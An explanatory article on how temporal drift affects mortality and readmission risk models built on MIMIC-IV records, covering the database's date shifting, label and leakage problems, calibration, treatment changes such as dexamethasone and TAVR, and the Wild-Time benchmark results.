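# Predicting hospital readmission and in-hospital mortality from MIMIC-IV records as treatments and patients change

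## The MIMIC-IV records, the two predictions and how they are scored

A hospital risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the probability of an outcome, commonly death during the stay or return to hospital soon after discharge. Doctors and nurses can use the estimate to decide whom to watch more closely, or whom to telephone in the week after discharge. The model is trained on past patients whose outcomes are known, but the hospital keeps changing after training ends. Doctors adopt new treatments, the mix of patients changes, and staff code and chart differently. A model trained on patients from 2010 may therefore give wrong probabilities for patients in 2018. Temporal drift is change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome.

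Measuring temporal drift requires many years of records from the same place. Much of the public research uses one database, MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), and its peculiarities limit what that research can show.

### What the database holds

MIMIC-IV contains de-identified records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produce it together, and researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement can download it. According to its documentation, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), version 3.1 covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The other 223,452 had 546,028 hospital admissions, and 65,366 people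 had 94,458 ICU stays.

MIMIC-IV leaves out patients who came to Beth Israel only for planned surgery and never passed through the emergency department or intensive care. Its admissions therefore do not quite represent the whole hospital, let alone American hospitals in general.

The records come from two computer systems. The hospital-wide system supplies laboratory results, prescriptions and ICD codes, the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that the hospital uses for billing. The bedside system in intensive care supplies vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, along with infusions, fluid outputs and support such as mechanical ventilation. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, point out that laboratory results cover the whole hospital stay, whereas frequent vital signs exist only while the patient is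 in intensive care. A model that needs hourly heart rates therefore works only for intensive-care patients, and models for all admissions must rely on codes, laboratory results and prescriptions. The data are deliberately uncleaned, so implausible values remain.

Studies using MIMIC-IV do not all include the same patients, because the database has changed between versions. Version 1.0 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2021, *MIMIC-IV*), released in March 2021, has records up to 2019. Version 2.0 dropped newborns and added deaths outside the hospital, taken from state records, up to one year after a patient's last discharge. Version 2.1 withheld 15,748 patients as a private test set. Version 3.0, released in July 2024, added the years 2020 to 2022, and version 3.1 followed in October with minor corrections.

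No version of MIMIC-IV includes care at other hospitals or the true dates of events. If a patient leaves Beth Israel and enters another Boston hospital a week later, MIMIC-IV has no record of that admission.

### How the dates work

To protect privacy, the database's makers add a random number of days to every date in a patient's record, which moves the record to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. All dates for one patient shift by the same amount, so two blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart, and a readmission nine days after discharge remains nine days after. The shift differs between patients, so their dates cannot be compared, and two people with admissions in "2130" may have come to the hospital ten years apart.

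Researchers cannot study change over time from the shifted dates alone. Johnson and colleagues therefore added year groups, so that researchers could account for changes in medical practice. Each patient has an anchor year, which is a year on the shifted calendar, and a year group, which is the true three-year range in which the anchor year fell. The year groups are 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 and, since version 3.0, 2020–2022. MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020) lists this approximate dating among the major changes from MIMIC-III, the previous database.

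In an example from the MIMIC online documentation, a patient has the anchor year 2153 and the year group 2008–2010. An admission in 2153 therefore took place in 2008, 2009 or 2010, one in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011, and one in 2155 took place between 2010 and 2012. In general, if the anchor year is *A* and the year group starts in the true year *g*, an admission in shifted year *a* took place between *g* + (*a* − *A*) and *g* + (*a* − *A*) + 2.

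So every admission has a three-year window, but the window matches an official year group only when the admission is a multiple of three years from the anchor year. The 2154 admission in the example straddles two groups, and if its three possible years are equally likely, the chance that it belongs to 2011–2013 is one in three. The same patient's 2159 admission took place in 2014–2016, although the patient's year group is still 2008–2010. Assigning every admission to its patient's year group will therefore put some later care among the early records and blur the differences over time that a drift study is meant to measure.

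Studies can reduce this problem by using one stay per patient. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, randomly selected one intensive-care admission within each patient's year group. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, assigned each patient's first intensive-care stay to the patient's year group, but warned that a stay can fall in a calendar year next to its group. Splitting the data by the dates in the records is worse than either approach. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, divided admissions into training and test sets by admission date. If those were the shifted dates, the split was in effect random with respect to real time, and the test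 set did not show how well the models predict outcomes for later patients.

A study of drift in MIMIC-IV has at most five points in time, or four if it uses a version before 3.0, so it cannot show whether a change happened gradually or in one particular month.

### The two predictions

Both prediction tasks come from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that trains models on records from 2008–2013 and tests them on records from 2014–2019. Each admission is one record, and models predict whether the patient died during that hospital stay and whether the patient returned to hospital within fifteen days.

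Death in hospital is easier to define than readmission, because the MIMIC admissions table has a field that is 1 if the patient died during the stay and 0 if the patient left alive. A patient who goes home and dies the next day counts as a survivor. The death rate depends heavily on which patients are in the sample and when follow-up starts. Johnson and colleagues report death in 2.1% of hospital admissions in version 2.2, and in 11.6% of intensive-care stays. Guo and colleagues counted deaths in the seven days starting four hours into intensive care, and found rates of 7.1% to 7.4% across the four year groups. Uddin and colleagues included only patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, and 13.4% of those died before leaving hospital.

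The readmission label has to be computed from admission and discharge times. It is "yes" if the patient's next admission begins less than fifteen days after discharge. PyHealth, an open-source library for health prediction models, computes it this way and leaves out each patient's last admission, since there is no next one to compare it with. That omission is one of several choices that make the label less reliable than it looks. A smaller problem is that the hospital sometimes opens a new account for an organ donor who has just died, and the account appears as a separate, very short admission. A program that does not check for these accounts will count them as readmissions.

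The two predictions are made at different times. A death prediction is useful early in a stay, when staff can still change the treatment, and the hospital learns the outcome when the patient dies or goes home. Guo and colleagues made the prediction four hours after arrival in intensive care, and Uddin and colleagues at 48 hours; both used only information available by then. Of the 65,366 first intensive-care stays that Uddin and colleagues started with, 1,994 ended in death in the unit before 48 hours, so a prediction made at 48 hours comes too late for those patients. A readmission prediction should be made at discharge, when staff can still arrange a visit or keep the patient longer. The hospital then waits up to fifteen days to learn the outcome.

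A model should use only information that exists when the prediction is made. MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page explains that trained staff assign ICD codes at discharge, after reading the signed notes, so the codes aren't available until after it is known whether the patient died in hospital. Ramadan and colleagues trained models only on these codes and got near-perfect results, with an AUROC (a ranking score explained below) of 0.976 for the simplest model. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict something within the same admission, 37 used such codes as inputs. Using information that would not exist when the prediction is needed is called leakage. The Wild-Time mortality task has it too, because Yao and colleagues use diagnosis and treatment codes as their only input. The problem is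 milder for readmission because the codes describe a stay that is already over. However, coders finish them only after the patient has left, and the time this takes uses up part of the fifteen days the prediction covers.

### Three ways the data can shift

Let *x* be a patient's features (age, codes, laboratory results) and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Yao and colleagues describe drift as a change in the joint distribution of *x* and *y* from one period to the next. This distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is the mix of patients and p(y|x) is the risk for a patient with given features. We write p₁ for the distribution in the training years and p₂ for the distribution in later years.

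In covariate shift the mix of patients changes and the risk for any given patient does not:

p₁(x) ≠ p₂(x), with p₁(y|x) = p₂(y|x).

The hospital starts to see more people over 80, say, but an 80-year-old with pneumonia is as likely to die as before.

In label shift the overall rate of the outcome changes, while the patients who have the outcome look as they always did, and so do those who do not:

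p₁(y) ≠ p₂(y), with p₁(x|y) = p₂(x|y).

In concept shift the risk for a patient with given features changes:

p₁(y|x) ≠ p₂(y|x).

A better treatment for heart failure would do this, since patients with the same record would now die less often.

Label shift overlaps with concept shift because, by Bayes' rule, it also changes p(y|x), multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor. If the death rate rises from 2% to 4% by pure label shift, the odds of death go up by a factor of (0.04/0.96) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 2.04, and a patient whose risk used to be 10% now has a risk of about 18%. Every patient's risk changes, but their ranking stays the same. Other forms of concept shift can move one group of patients above another in the ranking, which is much harder to correct.

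A table of patient characteristics is enough to reveal changes in p(x) and p(y). In the cohort of Guo and colleagues, the share of patients recorded as White fell from 75% in 2008–2010 to 61% in 2017–2019, while the share who stayed in intensive care for more than three further days rose from 29.8% to 35.2%. To find out whether p(y|x) has changed, which such a table cannot show, researchers have to fit a model and compare its predictions with what happened, so the choice of score matters.

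### AUROC, accuracy and calibration on ten patients

In an invented example, two of ten patients die. One model gives the patients the sound risks in the table below. Another model inflates these risks by multiplying the odds of each by four.

| Patient | Outcome | Sound risk | Inflated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 60% | 86% |
| 2 | survived | 40% | 73% |
| 3 | died | 30% | 63% |
| 4 | survived | 20% | 50% |
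| 5 | survived | 15% | 41% |
| 6 | survived | 10% | 31% |
| 7 | survived | 10% | 31% |
| 8 | survived | 5% | 17% |
| 9 | survived | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | survived | 5% | 17% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Two deaths and eight survivors make sixteen pairs. Patient 1 ranks above all eight survivors and patient 3 above seven of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

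AUROC depends on who is in the sample as well as on the model. If we remove patients 8, 9 and 10, who were obviously in little danger, ten pairs remain, and the model ranks nine of them correctly. The AUROC falls to 0.90 although no prediction and no patient's risk has changed. Covariate shift can lower a model's AUROC in a real hospital in the same way, so a lower AUROC in later years does not prove concept shift.

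Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, so it needs a cut-off. If the model predicts death for every risk above 50%, the sound risks lead to a prediction of death for patient 1 only, which is wrong for patient 3 and right for the other nine patients. Predicting survival for everyone is useless, but it is right for eight out of ten patients here and for about 98% of hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, where 2.1% of patients die. For this reason, Yao and colleagues score mortality by AUROC and use accuracy for readmission.

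Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. Of the patients a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Ten patients are too few to check this at each risk level, but they allow a cruder check, the observed-to-expected ratio. This is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its risks. Two patients died. The sound risks add up to 2.0, giving a ratio of 1, and the inflated risks add up to about 4.3, giving a ratio of 0.47. Guo and colleagues use a finer measure, the absolute calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted risks and a smooth curve of actual outcomes fitted against them.

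The inflated risks are badly wrong, but the AUROC and accuracy are unchanged. The AUROC is still 0.94 because the patients are in the same order. The accuracy is still nine out of ten because the inflated risks correctly flag patient 3 but wrongly flag patient 2. Whether the error matters depends on how the hospital uses the risks. A ward that can give three patients extra attention would choose patients 1, 2 and 3 from either column. A ward that calls a doctor for every risk above 25% would make three calls with the sound risks and seven with the inflated ones. A family told that the chance of death is 63%, when it is 30%, might make a different decision about treatment.

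A model would overstate the odds of death by that factor of four if half the patients in its training set died but only a fifth died where it was used. Uddin and colleagues had this kind of problem. Deaths were scarce in their intensive-care data, so they trained on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Their model ranked patients well, with an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.900 across the MIMIC-IV periods, but its raw probabilities were too high. When 13.4% of patients die, balanced batches multiply the odds by about 6.5, so a true risk of 10% becomes a predicted risk of roughly 42%. They had to recalibrate the model, adjusting its predicted risks to match real outcome rates, before its output could be read as a probability of death.

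## What new treatments and new patients do to a risk model

If a hospital never updates its risk model, a new treatment can make the predicted risks wrong for patients whose records look the same as those of earlier patients. A change in the mix of patients may not make the predictions wrong, even if the hospital's overall death rate jumps.

### Dexamethasone in COVID-19

In the RECOVERY trial, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 2,104 patients with COVID-19 in British hospitals to the steroid dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care, and counted deaths over the next 28 days. Because the assignment was random, the trial gives an unusually clean measure of the drug's effect on deaths. The table groups the results by the breathing support patients had when they joined the trial. Its last column gives the observed-to-expected ratio for a hypothetical model that learned the usual-care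 death rates and now predicts deaths among patients on the drug.

| Breathing support | Deaths, usual care | Deaths, dexamethasone | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 0.71 |
| Oxygen only | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 0.89 |
| Neither | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 1.27 |

The usual-care patients are a reasonable stand-in for what a model would have learned in the spring of 2020, since their death rate was similar to that of British COVID-19 patients. If anything, the ratios understate the drug's effect, because about 8% of the usual-care patients received dexamethasone and the patients assigned to the drug were, by chance, a year older on average. After adjusting for age, Horby and colleagues estimated that the drug lowered the death rate by 36% for ventilated patients and 18% for those on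 oxygen. For patients on neither, the apparent harm could be due to chance. Guidelines then recommended steroids only for patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, so the old model's ratio for everyone else should have stayed near 1.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in the trial's proportions, with 160 on ventilators, 600 on oxygen and 240 on neither. The old model predicts 257 deaths. If doctors give dexamethasone to everyone on a ventilator or oxygen, about 220 patients die, which is 0.86 times the predicted number. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.86 would correct the total, but the model would then give ventilated patients a 36% risk when 29% of them die. It would also lower the risk for patients with no breathing support from 14%, which was accurate, to 12%.

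With the drug, ventilated patients still have the highest risk and patients without breathing support the lowest. But the AUROC of a model that uses breathing support alone falls from 0.61 to 0.57, because the drug brought the groups' true risks closer together. Retraining cannot recover this loss, because the model already ranks the groups correctly. In a model with more inputs, the order of some pairs of patients would also change. If the drug cuts every risk within a group by the same proportion, a ventilated patient whose risk was 30% would now be at about 21%, and a patient on oxygen whose risk was 27% would be at about 24%.

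This can happen quickly. The trial team announced its first results on 16 June 2020, and British hospitals adopted the drug later the same day. MIMIC-IV's 2020–2022 year group includes patients from before and after that date, with no way to tell them apart.

### COVID-19 models before and after steroids

Ordinary hospital records are harder to interpret than a trial because other things change along with the drug. In the hospital cohort of *Inpatient COVID-19 mortality has reduced over time*, 26.1% of patients died within 28 days in the first wave and 13.1% in the second. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and severity on arrival, the risk in the second wave was still about half that in the first. Dexamethasone cannot explain a drop that large, because in RECOVERY it lowered deaths among all patients only from 25.7% to 22.9%. The antiviral remdesivir does not clearly explain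 it either. After adjustment, treated patients had a 16% lower death rate, but the uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect. Whatever the causes, a model trained on the first wave would have predicted roughly twice as many deaths in the second wave as occurred.

The 4C Mortality Score, a widely used risk score, adds up points for age, sex, other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen level, consciousness and two blood tests. Its developers built it on British patients from the first wave of COVID-19. In *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021) applied it to 76,588 British patients admitted between August 2020 and February 2021, of whom 54% received steroids. The AUROC was 0.78. They found the calibration good enough to leave the score unadjusted, although the odds of death were about 50% higher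 than predicted in some regions and about 14% lower in others.

The score did worse in Colombia. Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, followed 7,973 patients at seven hospitals and compared those from before and after steroids became routine in July 2020. The ranking of patients hardly changed, but the predicted risks became too high, most of all for high-risk patients, as in the RECOVERY arithmetic. Multiplying every patient's odds by one factor did not correct the score over the whole period, so the researchers also had to adjust the spread of the risks. The difference between the countries may be partly due to how many patients got dexamethasone, which 87% of the Colombian patients received. Sicker patients in the British second wave could also have offset part of the drug's benefit.

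A model can become less accurate even when the death rate stays steady. The Barcelona model in *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* covered three waves, in which 20.1%, 21.0% and 19.4% of patients died within 45 days. The average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 22.5% and then 23.5%, because later patients looked sicker on arrival, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 1.11 to 0.94 and then 0.83. Better treatment could explain this, but so could a change in the admitted patients that the model's inputs didn't capture. The AUROC also fell from 0.837 to 0.789, but with only 181 patients in the second wave and 366 in the third, that drop could be due to chance.

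### A procedure with a code of its own

Dexamethasone was an old drug, so a COVID-19 model could use the same inputs after June 2020 as before. Other treatments add a new input. Surgeons used to replace a narrowed aortic valve by opening the chest. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), a doctor instead passes a new valve into the heart on a catheter and implants it inside the old one.

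Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) received its procedure codes, its regulatory approval and its Medicare coverage on different dates. The new ICD-9 codes, 35.05 and 35.06, took effect on 1 October 2011, according to *Volume 3 New/Revised Codes* (2011) in AHA Coding Clinic, a coding guide from the American Hospital Association. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, applied that year's code changes to hospital discharges from the same day, so a patient admitted in late September could have one of the new codes. The Food and Drug Administration approved the procedure in November 2011 for patients unsuited to open surgery, according to JustCoding's *New codes for cardiology procedures added to manual*. Medicare's national coverage began on 1 May 2012, under CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD) for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)*. The first appearance of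 a TAVR code in a database therefore reflects when the code was introduced, and a hospital that performed the procedure earlier, in a trial for example, had no specific code for it.

A model trained on patients from 2008–2010 has no input for procedure code 35.05. Guo and colleagues, like many others, drew up the list of inputs from the training records and then applied it to later patients, so the software drops any code that appears only in the later records. They also removed any feature that fewer than 25 patients had, so the model might have no input for a new procedure even if the training set included its first months of use.

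In an invented example, 12% of patients with a badly narrowed heart valve and no valve procedure died during the training years, compared with 4% of those who had open surgery. A later patient gets a catheter valve. Once the new procedure code is dropped, the record looks like that of an untreated patient, and the model predicts a 12% risk of death. If the true death rate after the new procedure is 5%, the observed-to-expected ratio for these patients is 0.42. The error affects more patients as doctors use the procedure more, but the hospital-wide ratio may barely move because these patients are only one group.

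Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what *x* includes. If *x* includes the new code, the later years contain a kind of patient absent from the training years, and the risk for every other patient may be unchanged. That is covariate shift, though no model could have learned the new patients' risk from the training data. If *x* leaves the code out, patients with the same *x* now die less often, which is concept shift. The same distinction applies to dexamethasone, depending on whether the model has a drug input.

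Retraining as soon as the code appears solves only part of the problem. The earliest TAVR patients were those too frail for open surgery, so a model trained on them would associate the code with frailty. If doctors later offered the procedure to healthier people, the model would overestimate their risk. In October 2015, the switch to ICD-10 replaced 35.05 along with every other ICD-9 code, changing how hospitals recorded the procedure but not the treatment itself.

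### The same risks in a different mix of patients

Suppose now that no treatment changes. Low-risk patients die at a rate of 2% and high-risk patients at 10%. At first 80% of patients are low-risk, and the average death rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

Some years later only 60% are low-risk, and the average is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

If the share of high-risk patients rises from 20% in the early years to 40% in the later ones, a model that gives low-risk patients a 2% risk of death and high-risk patients a 10% risk predicts 36 deaths per thousand patients in the early years and 52 in the later ones. Both predictions are correct, even though deaths have risen by 44%. The model's observed-to-expected ratio stays at 1, and its AUROC hardly changes, from 0.68 to 0.69. This is pure covariate shift, and the model needs no repair.

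If the hospital treated the rise in the death rate as label shift, it would make the model's predictions worse. The correction would multiply every patient's odds of death by about 1.47, so the model would give high-risk patients a 14% risk and predict 74 deaths per thousand instead of 52.

The model stays calibrated only because its predictions are right for each group, and many models are right only on average. A model that predicts 2.5% for low-risk patients and 8% for high-risk patients also predicts 3.6% overall in the early years, because its two errors cancel. In the 60/40 mix it predicts 4.7% when 5.2% die, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.11. No patient's risk has changed, but the model's errors no longer cancel. A model with no input that separates the groups does worse, because it predicts 3.6% for everyone and its ratio rises to 1.44.

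An observed-to-expected ratio that moves away from 1 doesn't by itself prove that treatment has improved or got worse. The hospital has to compute the ratio within groups of patients defined by characteristics that matter for the outcome.

### How MIMIC-IV's intensive-care patients changed

Guo and colleagues published the characteristics of their intensive-care patients by year group. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction, because for the sepsis task they excluded patients who already had sepsis when the model made its prediction, four hours into the stay.

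| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,042 | 9,476 | 10,289 | 10,060 |
| Mean age | 63 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Women | 43% | 43% | 43% | 41% |
| Recorded as White | 75% | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| Died in hospital within seven days | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Stayed more than three further days | 29.8% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| Already had sepsis at four hours | 40% | 41% | 40% | 29% |

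Age, sex and the death rate barely changed in a decade. As in Barcelona, the death rate could have stayed flat because sicker patients and better care cancelled out. The rise in long stays came after 2013. A longer stay can mean that the patient was sicker or that no bed was free on an ordinary ward.

The largest demographic change is the fourteen-point fall in the share of White patients, but it is doubtful that this reflects a new population. Nine points of the fall came between the first two year groups, while age and sex stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues classified every patient as White or Other, so patients with no recorded race must be counted as Other. More missing race records would therefore lower the White share, just as more Black, Asian or Hispanic patients would.

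*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint about who is in such a category. It tested a mortality model on 4,400 MIMIC-IV intensive-care stays, with patients grouped as Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or Other. Of the 666 patients in Other, 17% died, against 10% of White patients and 9% of Black patients. Less common ethnic backgrounds seem unlikely to explain so large a difference. Many of the patients in Other may have arrived unconscious, which would make them both more likely to die and unable to answer a clerk's questions. This is a guess, but anyone with access to the database could check it by counting the unknown entries in each year group.

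The meaning of "Other" in the race field matters for any model that uses race as an input, as Guo and colleagues' models did. If "Other" partly means "too ill to ask", a model will learn to associate it with death. If clerks then start leaving the field blank for healthier patients too, the model will overestimate those patients' risk, although the patients themselves have not changed.

The same doubt applies to the sepsis row. The share of patients who already had sepsis at four hours fell by eleven percentage points in a single step, but the share already on a ventilator by then was 26% in 2008–2010 and 27% in 2017–2019. Researchers usually infer sepsis from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures together with signs of organ failure, so a change in when doctors place or enter those orders could cause the drop even if infections did not change.

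Average heart and breathing rates per intensive-care stay changed very little between the 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 year groups. In *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers*, Seidi, Roy and Das (2026) report that mean heart rate went from 84.9 to 83.9 beats a minute and mean breathing rate from 19.3 to 19.4 breaths. Both differences are statistically significant only because the samples are so large, with about 30,000 early stays and 11,000 late ones. A change of one beat per minute would hardly alter any patient's predicted risk. The standard deviation of breathing rates changed more, falling from 5.7 to 4.2. Seidi and colleagues suggest that different charting or a different mix of patients may explain this, though fewer implausible entries would also narrow the spread.

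Seidi and colleagues' comparison probably understates the change, because they assigned every stay to its patient's year group, whenever the stay occurred. Guo and colleagues, who kept only stays within the group's own years, found 9,042 patients for 2008–2010. Repeat stays in those three years can hardly account for the roughly 20,000 additional stays in Seidi and colleagues' early group. Much of that group must therefore be care from after 2010.

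### Unequal effects on patient groups

A new treatment can make a model's errors larger for some demographic groups than for others, even if the treatment works equally well in all of them. In RECOVERY, 23% of patients under 70 were on ventilators, against 1% of those aged 80 or more. Ventilators were also used for 26% of Black, Asian and other minority ethnic patients, against 12% of White patients. The old model overstates risk most for ventilated patients. Applying the trial's death rates for each kind of breathing support to these groups gives observed-to-expected ratios of about 0.84 for patients under 70, 0.91 for those aged 80 or more, 0.83 for minority ethnic patients and 0.87 for White patients. These ratios are approximate because they use the trial's average death rates, and real risks also vary with age. The gaps are modest, but they arise even though the model uses neither age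 nor ethnicity as an input.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes by different amounts in different patient groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence from surgery at American veterans' hospitals in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations in all. The models did not use race as an input.

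The results were mixed. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but it deteriorated faster for Black patients. All three models began 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and the gap grew. Differences in calibration between Black and White patients stayed mostly stable. The calibration gap between men and women narrowed in the pneumonia model, but only because the predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady, so a hospital that tracked only that gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness.

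Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between men and women to about its starting size in the readmission model but did not change it in the pneumonia model. Men had 91% of the operations, so recalibrating on all patients mostly fits the models to men.

A model's performance gap between patient groups can also reverse. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), a clinical risk model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other ages in the intensive-care units where it was trained, but better for them than for other ages in units of a different type. Patients' ages, illnesses and outcome rates all differed between the units. Although this comparison was between units, all three can also change over the years within one hospital.

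MIMIC-IV has too few deaths in each patient group for anyone to repeat the veterans' study with any precision. Al Noman and colleagues divided their 4,400 test stays into 30 groups by ethnicity, sex and insurance, and the median group had five deaths. Their model predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but two of five among Black women in the residual insurance category, where the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. These counts combine all the year groups, and splitting them by year group would leave the median group with about one death in each period.

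## The Wild-Time benchmark: trained on 2008–2013, tested on 2014–2019

Treatments, patients and record-keeping all change while a hospital model is in use. Yao and colleagues built the Wild-Time benchmark, a fixed set of data, splits and scores for comparing methods, to measure the combined effect of these changes. They compare a model's scores on held-out admissions from its training years with its scores on later admissions. The benchmark applies much the same test to yearbook photographs, satellite images, news headlines and the titles of scientific papers.

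Scores fell sharply on both the mortality and readmission tasks. The drop for mortality is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The mortality model also uses information that is unavailable during the hospital stay. For readmission, there is little evidence that drift caused the drop.

### From an admission to a list of codes

Yao and colleagues' code uses four files from MIMIC-IV 1.0: patients, admissions, diagnosis codes and procedure codes. The first two files supply the year group and the outcomes. For each admission, the code joins the ICD codes for diagnoses and treatments into one sequence and marks each code as one or the other. The model gets no age, sex, laboratory results, prescriptions or vital signs.

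One sample training record in the Wild-Time paper includes the diagnosis codes 560 (a blocked intestine), E878 (a complication of earlier surgery) and 311 (depression), and the treatment code 456 (removal of part of the small intestine). The patient did not return within fifteen days. In ICD-9, the headings 560, E878 and 456 each cover several more specific codes, so Yao and colleagues seem to have shortened the codes and merged related conditions.

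The model is a Transformer, a neural network that represents each code as a list of numbers and adjusts that list in light of the other codes in the same record. Under ordinary training, the computer looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average error over all *n* training admissions:

θ* = argmin (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the predicted risk for admission *i*, yᵢ is the actual outcome, and the error ℓ is the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability of that outcome. The formula contains no date, so an admission from 2008 counts as much as one from 2013. Yao and colleagues updated the parameters 3,000 times, using 128 admissions each time, or a little over three passes through the training data.

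The Wild-Time paper gives the dataset's size as 216,487 records in one place and 270,617 in another. Its breakdown by year group explains the difference.

| Year group | All admissions | Training portion (80%) | Held-out portion (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 76,066 | 60,851 | 15,215 |
| 2011–2013 | 69,644 | 55,714 | 13,930 |
| 2014–2016 | 67,417 | 53,932 | 13,485 |
| 2017–2019 | 57,490 | 45,990 | 11,500 |
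| Total | 270,617 | 216,487 | 54,130 |

The larger number counts every admission and the smaller one only the training portions.

Most of these patients must have stayed on ordinary wards, although Yao and colleagues describe the tasks as predictions for intensive-care patients. The benchmark's 270,617 admissions are almost three times the number of intensive-care stays in all of MIMIC-IV 3.1, which covers three more years, and none of the four files comes from the intensive-care part of the database. MIMIC-IV 1.0 contains roughly twice as many admissions as the benchmark, and Yao and colleagues do not explain which ones they left out. They may have kept only admissions with both a diagnosis code and a procedure code. They also do not mention removing newborns, whom version 1.0 still included and who would be easy to classify as survivors.

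The Wild-Time paper does not explain how the benchmark dated returning patients' later admissions. If it gave every admission its patient's year group, the training data includes some care from after 2013, and the measured drop in performance is probably smaller than the true one.

### One fixed split and one stream

In the main test, Eval-Fix, the model trains on 116,565 admissions from 2008–2013. Yao and colleagues measure its in-distribution score on 29,145 held-out admissions from the same years and its out-of-distribution score on all 124,907 admissions from 2014–2019. They tune the model's settings only on held-out admissions from the early years, as a hospital would have to, since it has no data on future patients.

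Wild-Time draws its held-out admissions at random and does not mention keeping each patient's admissions together. A patient with repeated stays for the same illness could therefore appear in both the training set and the held-out set with nearly identical codes. This would inflate the score for the early years more than for the later ones and enlarge the drop between them by an unknown amount.

Yao and colleagues compute a separate score for each later year group, *R*₁ for 2014–2016 and *R*₂ for 2017–2019, and report two summaries:

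average = (*R*₁ + *R*₂) / 2

worst = the smaller of *R*₁ and *R*₂

The average gives both year groups equal weight, although the first has about 10,000 more admissions. The AUROC is computed within each group, so it never compares a patient from 2014–2016 with one from 2017–2019. A general rise or fall in predicted risk between the groups does not affect the average.

The second test, Eval-Stream, simulates a hospital that updates its model every three years. The model trains on each year group in turn, for 500 training steps, and is then scored on the next group. This gives three scores, for 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. For the other datasets, Yao and colleagues test several periods ahead and record both the average and the worst score. For the hospital tasks they test only one year group ahead, so the two are the same. They present the streaming results as curves without a table,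 and the numbers that follow all come from the fixed split.

### Results of ordinary training

The table gives the scores for ordinary training, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three runs.

| Task and score | 2008–2013, held-out | 2014–2019, average | 2014–2019, worst year group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9 (0.6) | 72.9 (9.0) | 65.8 (12.3) |
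| Readmission within 15 days (accuracy) | 73.0 (2.9) | 61.3 (3.5) | 59.5 (3.7) |

Guessing would score 50 on AUROC, so the mortality model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing in the later years.

The table's average covers only two year groups, so doubling it and subtracting the worse group's score gives the better group's score, which is 80.0 for mortality (2 × 72.9 − 65.8) and 63.2 for readmission. Performance falls with time in Yao and colleagues' plots, so the better score belongs to 2014–2016. Mortality AUROC therefore fell from about 91 to 80 and then to 66 in 2017–2019, and the second drop was at least as large as the first.

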